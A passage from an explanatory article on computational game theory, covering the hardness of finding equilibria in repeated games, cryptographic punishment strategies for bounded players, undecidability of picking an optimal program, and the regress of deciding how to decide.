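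Because the same argument works for any original game, an algorithm that found equilibria of three-player repeated games could also find equilibria of two-player games played once. The two-player problem is PPAD-hard, meaning it is as hard as any in a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient method for finding one. The result still holds for approximate equilibria whose error shrinks polynomially as the game grows.

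This also affects learning algorithms. If an efficient algorithm were always a best response when everyone else used it, running it would produce an equilibrium. Unless PPAD problems can be solved efficiently, no efficient algorithm, including the no-regret methods in the previous section, has this property in all games with three or more players.

### Equilibria protected by encryption

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept this proof but dispute its importance. They argue that people want to find equilibria efficiently because players have limited computing power, so an equilibrium only needs to rule out deviations that such players could carry out. With this change, their algorithm finds approximate equilibria in polynomial time.

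Their method relies on the fact that punishers who coordinate their random choices can find a suitable punishment efficiently. The punishers then need a shared source of randomness that the player they are punishing cannot predict, even though all communication takes place through moves that everyone sees. The strategy has three phases:

- The players repeat a fixed cycle of actions.
- If one player departs from the cycle, each of the others uses its moves to broadcast a public encryption key, with some actions standing for 0 and the rest for 1. One punisher then chooses a random number and sends it to the others in encrypted form.
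- The punishers use this number to generate the same random-looking sequence and choose their punishing actions from it.

The punished player sees every message but cannot decrypt the number in polynomial time. A player with unlimited computing power could decrypt it and predict the punishments, so these strategies need not be an equilibrium in the sense used by Borgs and colleagues.

| | Borgs and colleagues | Halpern and colleagues |
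|---|---|---|
| Players' programs | Polynomial time, no private memory | Polynomial time, with private memory |
| Deviations that must not pay | Any strategy | Polynomial-time strategies |
| Unproved assumption | PPAD problems have no efficient randomised algorithm | Secure public-key encryption exists |
| Finding an approximate equilibrium | Intractable with three or more players | Efficient for any fixed number of sufficiently patient players |

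For every public key, there is a program with the matching private key built in, even if nobody can find it. If the strategies must remain an approximate equilibrium after every history, as in the stricter version by Halpern and colleagues, a player could switch to such a program after seeing the key. That version therefore limits how long the players use each key and ends each punishment after a fixed number of rounds.

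A player who adopts these strategies does not need a general checker, because the proof covers them. But the guarantee assumes that secure public-key encryption exists, and proving that would also settle the P versus NP question. The guarantee also applies to a sequence of ever larger games, and only from some unspecified size onwards, so it does not certify a strategy for one particular game. No polynomial-time program is exactly optimal, because a slightly slower one always does better.

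### When a search can find the best program

A search can find the best program, and check whether a given candidate is optimal, if there are finitely many candidates and a known number of steps is enough to calculate what each one earns. Both conditions are necessary.

Suppose first that programs may be at most *N* bits long but may run for any length of time. Against the waiting opponent, the best program is the one that waits longest before it first defects and then always defects. For any sufficiently short program M, one competitor runs M one step per round and defects once M halts. If M halts, the best program must wait at least as long as this competitor. Anyone who had the best program could therefore count the rounds before it defects and know how long to wait for every such M to halt. This would solve the halting problem, so no algorithm finds the best program for every *N*.

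Restricting the player's memory does not help if the opponent is unrestricted. Suppose the player must choose between two one-state automata, "always cooperate" and "always defect", and the opponent is the late cooperator, which defects until M halts. Under the long-run average, "always defect" earns 1 whether or not M halts, while "always cooperate" earns 3 if M halts and 0 if it does not. No program can choose correctly between the two for every M.

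Bounded optimality therefore guarantees that a best program exists among those the machine can run, but not that anyone can identify it. In a finite game with time limits on all programs, a search could in principle find it, but for the 8-megabyte computer, the number of programs to compare has 20 million digits.

### Deciding how to decide

A player that must choose its own program must also decide how to choose it. Looking for the best way to make that second decision would require a third, and so on without end. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) treats this regress as a general problem for theories that include cognitive limits. People eventually stop deliberating, and *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) examines what would make it rational to stop.

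Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that the regress does not make models of limited rationality inconsistent. He continues it beyond every finite level and obtains a model of how the agent perceives all its options, including every way of refining its perceptions. In that model, the agent must choose the option it perceives as best. This defends economists who assume that agents choose optimally, but the option an agent perceives as best may not be the best one.

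Halpern and Pass suggest a similar approach for machine games, in which a player starts with a few machines it understands. One of these "thinks" by producing further machines or better estimates of their costs. The player could stop thinking once it believed it had good enough alternatives. At every stage, it would make a best response only relative to the machines and estimates it had so far.

In Russell and Subramanian's approach, a designer chooses the agent's program, so the agent does not have to justify it. This is reasonable when the designer has more time and a larger computer than the agent, and can use the result of one search for many later decisions. In the mail-sorting example, the designer can complete this search. But a designer that is itself a program faces the computability limits described earlier when it has to judge arbitrary policies against arbitrary opponents.

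Selection could also find a good program in place of a designer, if programs that earn more replace those that earn less. Nobody needs to understand why the surviving program is good. Russell and Subramanian mention a related idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the example of a department's procedure for admitting doctoral students. The best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating, but it matters only that it exists and that some process leads to it.

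However, selection depends on payoffs programs have already received, so it can favour a program whose mistakes the opponent has not yet punished. The testing opponent may leave mistakes unpunished for billions of rounds. Selection also cannot confirm that a policy is optimal, because it cannot distinguish the lapsing policy from "always defect" until M halts.
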